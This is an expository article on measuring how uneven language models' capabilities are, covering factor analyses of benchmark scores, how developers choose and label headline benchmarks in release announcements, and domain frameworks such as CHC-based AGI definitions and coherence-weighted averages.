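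Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variance. BBQ had one of the highest loadings on reasoning, which led Desai and colleagues to test it. The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models, but a second statistical method produced similar groups. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, which is a good reason to think these two factors are distinct, although the models also differed in many other ways.

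Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. They found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human studies, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The four-factor structure they expected from theories of human intelligence did not fit.

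Tests from the same subject did not always correlate strongly. Ilić and Gignac divided questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics into a test of quantitative reasoning and a test of mathematical accomplishment. The two correlated at only 0.35, the lowest of any pair, while US history and health correlated at 0.95. Correcting for the limited reliability of the short mathematics tests raises their correlation only to about 0.44.

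Researchers also label the same benchmark differently. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely continuation of a short description. Desai and colleagues follow HELM in labelling it reasoning. Ilić and Gignac class it as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge, then found that it belonged with the comprehension tests.

#### Epoch AI's single capability number

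Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

This has the same form as Lin and Lin's formula, where σ is the S-shaped curve, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variance between models.

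Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, and some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

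*Principal component analysis* could detect the same pattern if it appeared across many benchmarks. It finds the combination of scores that captures the most variance between models, then the combination that captures the most of what remains. The first component is usually close to overall ability. A second might separate models strong in coding and weak in vision from models with the opposite strengths. A small second component would mean models differ little in this respect, but each could still be much better at coding than at vision.

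### How the sample of models affects the factors

Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor depends heavily on two models, both large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. These two scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, while the next highest score was 1.04 and most were below zero. They account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning scores across all 29 models. Without them, the analysis might have found a different factor or none.

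The correlation between two domains also depends on the range of ability in the sample. Suppose a model's score in each domain is its general level plus an amount specific to that domain, and these amounts are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general levels have a standard deviation of 20 points across the sample, the correlation is 400 / (400 + 25), or 0.94. In a sample where general levels have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 25 / (25 + 25), or 0.50. The typical gap between a model's two scores is about 7 points in both samples.

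Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that general factors are largely a stand-in for model size. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. With ordinary percentage scores, one factor made up 72% of the variance explained by all the factors, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Size explains only part of the correlation between tasks, however, since removing its effect from the scores lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48.

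Whether the same answers suggest one main ability or three can also depend on the scale of the scores. Kearns converted the percentages to a logistic scale, on which a rise from 95% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 54%. The analysis then gave three large factors, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the explained variance. The split appeared without any adjustment for size, so it is not evidence that the original dominant factor was only size.

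Kearns also doubts that language models form a population in the way people do. Developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and newer models quickly replace older ones. Public leaderboards contain many slight variants of the same model. Partly for this reason, Ilić and Gignac cut their list from 3,862 models to 591. They got very similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so the variants probably did not create their general factor.

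Even a perfect sample would not show what a general factor means. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that two related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability combined with two specific ones. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need other evidence, such as whether training that improves one skill also improves the other.

### Why high correlations allow large gaps

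Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in law, and 20, 40 and 60 in mathematics. The correlation between the domains is a perfect 1, yet every model scores 30 points lower in mathematics. The calculation subtracts each domain's average from its scores, which removes any gap that all the models share. Factor analysis of correlations has the same limitation.

For any two domains, the average squared gap across a sample of models is

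(x̄ − ȳ)² + sₓ² + sᵧ² − 2·r·sₓ·sᵧ

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the two domains' average scores, *sₓ* and *sᵧ* are their standard deviations across models, and *r* is the correlation. In the example, *r* is 1 and the standard deviations are equal, so the last three terms cancel out. The first term is still 30², or 900.

In Ilić and Gignac's data, US history and health scores had a correlation of 0.95, but their averages were 65.3% and 50.1%, with standard deviations of 31.5 and 19.6 points. The formula gives a typical gap between a model's two scores (the square root of the average squared gap) of about 21 points. The history questions may have been easier, so this gap does not prove that the models were worse at health, but the high correlation doesn't rule that out.

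A single capability number can also predict uneven scores. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 2 in Ho and colleagues' formula, and α is 1 for both. A model with a capability of 1 would score 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points, while a model with a capability of 5 would score 99% and 95%, a gap of 4 points. The formula ranks models in the same order on both benchmarks, but the gap between a model's two scores depends on its capability.

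High correlations do imply small gaps when researchers compare each model with other models. If they express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model, the typical gap between a model's scores in two domains is √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the domains. With a correlation of 0.95, that is 0.32 standard deviations. A profile on this scale helps people choose between models because it shows where each one is unusually strong or weak.

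The jaggedness index, however, compares models with people. If every model scored 2 human standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1 below it in visual puzzles, each would have an index of 1.5, but none would look uneven compared with the other models. For the same reason, merging domains because they rank models alike can hide gaps between those domains, as it would with STEM and Humanities in *UrduMMLU*.

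### Coding and science scores in 2024–2026 models

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding and science scores for 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. The coding test was SWE-bench Verified, and the science test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. The two scores had a correlation of 0.72, but the gap between them varied widely from model to model. The table shows six of the models, with scores in percent and gaps in percentage points.

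| Model | Coding | Science | Science minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| o1 | 41.0 | 78.0 | 37.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.6 | 41.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 91.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 74.1 | −5.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly the same coding score, but one had a gap of 37 points and the other almost none. The gap also tended to shrink as models improved. Amin's best-fitting line is

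science = 0.513 × coding + 46.4

On this line, a model that scores 20% in coding scores about 57% in science, a gap of 37 points. At 80% in coding, the gap is about 7 points.

Amin takes the positive correlation as a sign that coding and science skills reinforce each other. The correlation alone can't show this, because newer models are generally better at both, which would produce a positive correlation even if neither skill helped the other. The correlation also depends on which models are included. It was above 0.87 within each developer that had at least four models in the data, higher than across all 34 models.

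Most of the scores came from the models' developers, and test settings can change a model's profile. When GPT-5.4 used more computation to answer, its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict. Part of the difference between other models' profiles may therefore come from how their developers ran the tests.

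## Surveys of the benchmarks developers choose to report

Most of the scores people see for a new model come from its developer's release announcement, usually a blog post or press release with a table of results. A *headline benchmark* is one the developer chooses to show there. The developer also writes the headings above these benchmarks and often runs the tests, so a profile built from headline benchmarks depends on the developer's choices as well as on the model.

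### Which tests developers showed in 2025

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark highlighted in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A benchmark counted only if the announcement named it and gave a score in a main table or figure. The resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

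The developers had few tests in common. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most frequent, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent, MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages, appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth, the mathematics tournament HMMT 2025, in 16.0%. The percentages of announcements fit a total of 94 rather than 139, probably because Baack and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as one release.

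If two developers each reported AIME 2025 scores in 46.8% of their announcements and chose independently, both would report them in only 22% of pairs of announcements, one from each developer. This is one reason collections of developer-reported scores, such as WildScores, are mostly empty.

Some of the fragmentation is harmless because the survey covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and there is no reason to test an image generator on competition mathematics. The 63.2% figure therefore probably overstates how much developers of similar models differ in the benchmarks they report.

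Still, the benchmarks' popularity varied a lot between groups of developers. MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, ranked second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. MMLU ranked first among fully open-source models and 35th among closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Headline profiles of closed and open-source models would therefore tend to use different tests, even if both profiles had a domain called "knowledge".

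#### A taxonomy based on what test makers claim

Developers describe the same skill in different words, so Baack and colleagues built their own taxonomy of domains. They read what each benchmark's makers claimed it measures, grouped similar claims, and revised the groups through discussion until they had eight broad categories and 22 narrower ones. For example, "agentic task execution" covers using tools, following rules while using them, and planning. One benchmark can belong to several categories.

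One researcher assigned all the labels. The others reviewed them and discussed the unclear cases, but nobody else labelled the benchmarks independently, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. The taxonomy also relies on the benchmark makers' claims, which can be wrong, as Desai and colleagues found with the bias test BBQ.

The survey covers a single year, so it can't show long-term trends. It also leaves out model cards and system cards, the longer documents in which developers describe a model's testing and risks. Most importantly for measuring unevenness, it records only the tests developers reported, so it can reveal gaps in reporting but not whether developers withheld scores or whether the missing results were bad.

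### One test under several labels

LiveCodeBench was the third most popular benchmark in the survey. Its makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also listed it under skills for AI agents. Alibaba's labels for it included "post-training" and "text". xAI first labelled it "Coding" and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across all the benchmarks.

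If a researcher builds profiles using the developers' own labels, a strong LiveCodeBench score could raise one model's coding average and another's reasoning average.

In September 2026, OpenAI listed a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam under "Computer Use" in its results for GPT-6 Astra. By November, OpenAI was using it as evidence of skill in professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The table shows how moving this one test from computer use to professional work affects the September scores, using only the results given as percentages.

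| Heading for Agents' Last Exam | Computer use average (%) | Professional average (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 74.9 | 63.9 | 10.9 |
| Professional | 82.7 | 63.2 | 19.5 |

The gap between the two domains nearly doubles. Either label is reasonable, since in the test an agent carries out multistep professional tasks on a computer.

### What "general" tests cover

Of the announcements, 74.5% highlighted at least one of the most popular tests of what Baack and colleagues call general knowledge application. The researchers examined the subject mix of five of these tests, leaving out MMMLU because it reuses MMLU's questions.

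| Test | Largest subjects |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10% |
| MMMU | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17% |
| MMLU-Pro | Mathematics 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9% |
| MMLU | STEM 33%, humanities 23%, other 23%, social sciences 21% |

GPQA Diamond contains no history, law or economics. It was built for research on how people can check answers that even experts find hard to verify, not to measure general knowledge.

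Baack and colleagues conclude that all five tests focus heavily on STEM subjects. That is too strong for MMLU, where STEM makes up only a third of the questions. But when each test counts equally, as in a table of headline scores, the five together clearly lean towards STEM, with about 62% of the weight on science, mathematics, computing and engineering. Pooling the questions from all five tests would lower that share to about 42%, because the larger tests also cover a broader range of subjects.

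The overlap can make a real gap between mathematics and other knowledge look smaller. Suppose a model scores 30 points higher in mathematics than in every other subject. If its "general knowledge" score comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where mathematics has 41% of the weight, the profile shows a gap of only 0.59 × 30, or about 18 points.

Mistakes in a test can create a gap instead. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence conflicted with the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If those answers are all wrong, and the same share is wrong across all questions in these subjects, a model with perfect knowledge would lose about 5 points. More than 60% of mentions of the test in 2025 announcements came after this review.

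The tests also mix knowledge with reasoning. According to Baack and colleagues, all five distinguish the two but none defines the difference. MMLU-Pro, for example, has more wrong options for each question and more college-level problems, both meant to test more reasoning than MMLU does. A developer could present a high score as evidence of either skill.

### How headline tests change the spread

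Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by a score that combines the number of developers and the number of releases that used each one. The fifteen most popular give some areas several entries and many areas none:

- Four are mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and MATH. The first two are the same competition in successive years.
- Three test coding: LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot.
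- Six test general knowledge and reasoning. Three of them are MMLU, its translation and its harder successor.
- The other two are SimpleQA, which tests facts, and IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

In Baack and colleagues' taxonomy, ten of the fifteen tests have a mathematics label. The paper reports this share as 41.7%, but that is the share of the 24 labels assigned, and the share of tests is 67%. One of the ten is GPQA Diamond, which has no questions classed as mathematics, though many science problems involve calculation.

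The fifteen benchmarks cover only seven of the 22 categories. The missing categories include long documents, translation, planning, tool use, health and writing style. Developers did test some of these skills, but they seldom used the same benchmarks as each other. During 2025, announcements included fewer tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning and more tests of agents. All 12 benchmarks for planning were published that year.

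These gaps could make a model's spread look too large or too small. In the table, a hypothetical model's score in each domain is either high or 30 points lower. The middle column treats each of the fifteen headline tests as a domain, and the last column gives each of the 22 categories one score.

| Where the model is strong | Standard deviation, 15 headline tests | Standard deviation, 22 categories |
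|---|---|---|
| Only mathematics and coding | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Everything in the top fifteen except factual recall, but nothing else | 7.5 | 13.4 |

In the first row, mathematics and coding are only two of the 22 categories but account for seven of the fifteen headline tests. The headline scores therefore split almost evenly between high and low, which puts their spread close to its maximum. In the second row, the headline tests omit most of the weak domains, so the model looks more even than it is.

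The second row is probably closer to practice, because developers have a reason to leave out weak results and little reason to look for domains where their models fail. The survey doesn't include withheld scores, so it can't confirm this. Developers also favour hard tests that leave room for improvement, and low scores on those can widen the spread.

According to Baack and colleagues, none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or safety, including whether a model resists instructions hidden in the material it reads. This gap doesn't affect a profile limited to skills, but someone choosing a model from headline scores alone would have had no information about these risks.

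### Announcements from late 2026

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of scores under nine headings, including one for alignment, which would have been unusual in 2025. The table shows how many rows include a score for at least one other developer's model, and in how many such a model scored better than Astra.

| OpenAI's heading | Rows | Rows with another developer's score | Rows where Astra trails |
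|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Professional | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Coding | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Academic | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Science and health | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Alignment | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two of the five losses are substantial. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, it scored 61.2 against 65.7. The other three losses, all in coding, are by about a point or less. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but it trails a Claude model on half of the coding rows in OpenAI's own table.

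The opening paragraph gives a much more even impression than the tables. It mentions three scores, all between 98% and 100%.

| Scores counted | Number | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the opening paragraph | 3 | 0.9 |
| Averages under the eight headings other than alignment | 8 | 15.3 |
| Every score under those headings given as a percentage | 31 | 21.7 |

Neither 21.7 points nor 0.9 points is a fair estimate of Astra's unevenness, since these are raw percentages. One of the three opening scores is 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, though the score may be lower simply because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. OpenAI reported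 both results, but the second appears only after the opening.

OpenAI also selects among scores within each test by reporting the highest result at any effort setting, which controls how much computation a model uses to answer. Scores in different rows may therefore come from different settings. Outsiders can't easily check eight of the 40 rows, which OpenAI labels as internal tests. In the 2025 survey, developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. OpenAI had the most, with ten.

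#### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, counted fourteen benchmarks in Anthropic's table. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted fifteen lines of scores, because one benchmark has two. A new Claude model leads on thirteen of the fifteen lines. The benchmarks include FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 for coding, CyScenarioBench for cybersecurity, AA-Briefcase for office work, a business automation test and tests of protein design.

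Fable lost the automation test to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% to 53.9%. Its other loss was to Anthropic's own cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, on AA-Briefcase, which Anthropic reported on two lines. Fable met the tasks' written requirements more often, but Opus came out slightly ahead when the models' work was compared directly. If Anthropic had shown only one of these results, Fable would have looked either better or worse than Opus at office work, depending on which one it showed.

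The table also combines two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. The table takes its leading cybersecurity and protein-design scores from Mythos and its coding scores from Fable. A profile that takes the better score on every line would describe a product that most users can't get.

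#### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI followed on November 17 with GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The benchmarks Newsroom America describes include Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science, the Vals Science Index, FrontierCode 2.0, LifeVal and Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

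All three announcements report FrontierCode, but not the same version of it. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and 64.5% on two parts of version 1.1. Anthropic's November table lists the same model at 42.8% on version 2.0. Switching a profile to the newer version would therefore lower the model's coding score by at least 10 points, even though the model had not changed. Different effort settings also make the scores harder to compare, since Fable ran at the second-highest setting on that test and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium.

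### What system cards add

Developers can reasonably reply that an announcement is only a summary. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it directed readers to the system card for a detailed set of further safety and capability tests.

Among the less flattering details in the system card for Fable 5.2, Franzen reports that raising Fable from the second-highest effort setting to the highest lowered its FrontierCode score, while the average cost per task reached $44.70. The card also notes that developers had used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, which weakens the comparison between Mythos and OpenAI's cybersecurity model.

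The launch table probably leaves out at least one loss that the other document contains. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews charts from both documents and finds Opus 5.5 ahead of Fable on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, two tests in which a judge assesses finished pieces of work. GDPval-AA is not one of the two losses that Franzen found in the launch table. Together, the two results suggest that Fable is weaker than Opus 5.5 at work that is hard to mark objectively, which the launch table shows on only one line.

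A system card doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in an announcement, because it has a different purpose. The capability chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the areas in which OpenAI tracks severe risks. They don't cover how well the model translates or handles long documents.

### Relevance and success

Developers have good reasons to change the tests they show. Tests saturate quickly, and 71.9% of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey were less than about three years old. Products also have different users. Mowshowitz says Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable 5.2 for the hardest projects in coding, finance and science. It therefore makes sense to test Fable mainly on difficult technical tasks.

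This is selection for relevance, in which a developer chooses tests because they match what people will use the model for. Selection for success means choosing tests because the model did well on them. It can remove most of the spread, as in the ten-domain example when only the five best domains were shown.

The two are hard to separate because developers also train models for the work their users want. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments, and it reported seven rows of professional results. Even a developer that chose every test before seeing a score would tend to pick areas where its model was strong. The results would accurately describe how the model performs in its intended uses but would be a poor guide to its skills as a whole.

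How a developer treats bad results gives some evidence of whether it selects tests for relevance or for success. A developer that selects only for relevance should keep a test after its model loses on it, as OpenAI did with Humanity's Last Exam and Anthropic did with the automation test. If a developer drops a test that models can still improve on, just after its own model has fallen behind, selection for success becomes more likely. A missing test proves little by itself. For instance, OpenAI's September tables leave out GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, but that doesn't show that Astra did badly on it.

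The September tables give mixed evidence. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both have percentage scores on 15 of the capability rows. Astra leads on 14 of these, and its average lead across all 15 is 5.3 points. Yet it trails Fable on Artificial Analysis' index, whose tests OpenAI did not choose. This difference could arise because OpenAI chose to report benchmarks on which Astra does well, or because it trained Astra for the listed tasks. Epoch AI's index, which OpenAI also doesn't control, puts Astra slightly ahead.

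In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque and colleagues (2024) compared methods for predicting future values, such as sales, on many datasets, then checked how the rankings would change if a researcher reported only some of them. By choosing which four datasets to report, the number most studies in the field use, a researcher could make 46% of the methods look like the best and place 77% in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. These results concern rankings, and forecasting methods may change places more easily than language models, but they show that a win on a few tests can be weak evidence when the winning method's developers chose the tests.

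Developers can also select among versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that a few developers could test many private versions and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about two standard errors above their true level. A developer that did this in only one domain would make its model look stronger in that domain, relative to the others, than it really was.

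## Frameworks that set the domains before testing

Developers who choose their own headline tests also choose, in effect, the domains in their models' profiles. Researchers can avoid this by adopting a list of domains from outside AI benchmarking, usually from psychology or labour statistics, before testing any model, so that nobody can regroup the questions to suit the scores. They still have to decide how many domains to use, how much weight to give each one and how to combine the tests within it, and each of these decisions can change the measured unevenness.

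### Abilities, skills or uses

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, describe three kinds of domain list. One consists of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and is based on research on human thinking. The leading theories have about ten to twenty top-level abilities, enough to show important strengths and weaknesses but few enough to fit in a model's documentation. However, testing only for human abilities may miss skills that humans lack. And without research linking cognitive tests to practical work, users can't easily tell what a high score means for them.

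A list of practical skills, such as writing, coding and mathematics, is easier for users to understand, and many benchmarks already test such skills. But these lists can be very long. The US Department of Labor's database of occupations has 232 work activities, and the European Commission's ESCO list has about 14,000 skills. Lists this long are hard to test and read, and making a shorter one means choosing which skills to include, perhaps without a good principle for the choice. Skills also vary between cultures and may change as AI alters education and jobs.

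A longer list of domains also tends to widen the gap between a model's best and worst scores by chance. If a model had a true accuracy of 80% in all 232 work activities and answered 100 questions in each, its best score would still be about 22 points higher than its worst.

The third kind of list is based on deployed impacts, meaning the tasks people and businesses actually use AI for. Morris and colleagues think policymakers may find it especially valuable. But the economic value of a task changes with time and place, and data on use always lag behind events. People also have little reason to keep giving models tasks that the models fail at, so a list based on use could leave out some weaknesses.

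### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human abilities in three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking unrelated pieces of information, at the bottom. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis of people's test scores, and nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow it.

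*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted this theory for AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100, and divides each into parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (discovering an unstated rule from feedback). Hendrycks also led the earlier work on MMLU, whose subject groups were not based on such a theory.

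The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025, converted to percentages of each domain's points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
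| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 57 |
| Standard deviation | 26.9 | 31.3 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and lower in none, yet its scores are more uneven. Those for storage, retrieval and speed stayed the same while most of the others rose.

The profile shows a weakness in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep information from recent experience, such as a conversation the day before. None of the fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025 tested this ability. But the profile doesn't measure skill beyond the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra, which solved two open Erdős problems, could not score higher. Coding is not among the ten domains or their parts.

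Some of the low scores reflect missing input types. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for visual and auditory processing because it could not handle images or sound. That limitation matters to users, but the visual score is weak evidence of how well the model would reason about a picture if it could process one.

Models can also work around a weakness. A long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) can partly make up for the lack of long-term memory, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and try to score the underlying ability instead. GPT-5 therefore gets no points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), even if it would make fewer with web search.

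Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but do not require a fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers. But two testers may then give the same model different scores, as the researchers accept.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published another list of ten domains, which they call faculties, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

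The two lists are the same length but divide skills very differently. The table shows where the main parts of each domain from Hendrycks and colleagues would go in the other list.

| Hendrycks and colleagues' domain | Google DeepMind's faculties |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation |
| Mathematics | Reasoning, problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, executive functions, social cognition, problem solving |
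| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Visual processing | Perception, problem solving |
| Auditory processing | Perception, generation |
| Speed | None |

GPT-5 scores 70% in on-the-spot reasoning, but moving its points to the new headings can reveal a gap. Deduction and induction would go to reasoning, where GPT-5 has 4 of 6 points (67%). Theory of mind would go to social cognition, where it has 2 of 2 (100%). Planning and adaptation would join working memory under executive functions, where it has 5 of 12 (42%). The highest and lowest of these three scores are 58 percentage points apart.

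Memory shows the opposite effect. GPT-5 scores 90% on general knowledge, 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval. Pooling all three under memory gives 43%, which hides both the model's wide knowledge and its inability to retain anything new. These conversions are rough because some storage tests could count as learning, and Google DeepMind's researchers leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty.

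Their taxonomy includes skills that the other list barely covers or omits, including coding, negotiation, ignoring distractions and judging how likely one's own answer is to be right. It leaves out image generation because people cannot do it directly, although image generation provides half of GPT-5's visual processing points under the other list. It also leaves out speed, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The researchers recommend measuring speed across all the faculties instead.

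They propose testing in three stages:

1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, target particular abilities, and vary in difficulty and format, and an independent party should check them and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and report how uncertain each estimate is.

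The human sample puts the faculties on a common scale, which the percentages in Hendrycks and colleagues' profiles lack. In those profiles, 40% in vision and 40% in working memory are shares of the available points, and the two scores may not be equally unusual among people.

Google DeepMind's researchers would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. This suits someone who wants to know how a product will perform, but it can change what a test measures. For example, a question about a historical event tests memory only if the system can't look up the answer. The researchers therefore recommend giving people in the comparison group the same tools.

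The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* are hypothetical, partly because good tests don't exist for every faculty. When Google DeepMind announced the paper, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so half of the ten faculties had a large gap in testing when the taxonomy appeared.

### Making weak domains count more

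Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an average can mislead. A model could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage at all, and its usefulness would suffer badly. They recommend showing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average, in which strong domains make up less for weak ones. The generalized mean of *n* domain scores is

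Aₚ = [(1/n) · Σ sᵢᵖ]^(1/p)

Here *sᵢ* is the score in domain *i*, and the exponent *p* sets how much weak domains count. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When *p* is 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull close to zero. Values of *p* below −1 bring the result still closer to the lowest score.

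No single value of *p* is obviously right, so Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

A = ½ · ∫₋₁¹ Aₚ dp

The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores in the table is 57. The average of their square roots is about 7.0, and squaring that gives 49, the result for *p* = 0.5. For *p* at or below 0, GPT-5's zero for storage would make the result zero or undefined. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of about 0. The final coherence score is 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. Fourati uses an average of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the table's 57, but this makes little difference.

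The tiny number used as a floor matters much more. The next table shows GPT-5's result recalculated for three levels of long-term storage. The floor is one millionth of a full score, which reproduces Fourati's geometric mean.

| Long-term storage (%) | Ordinary average | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0 | 23 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 36 |
| 30 | 60.0 | 54 |

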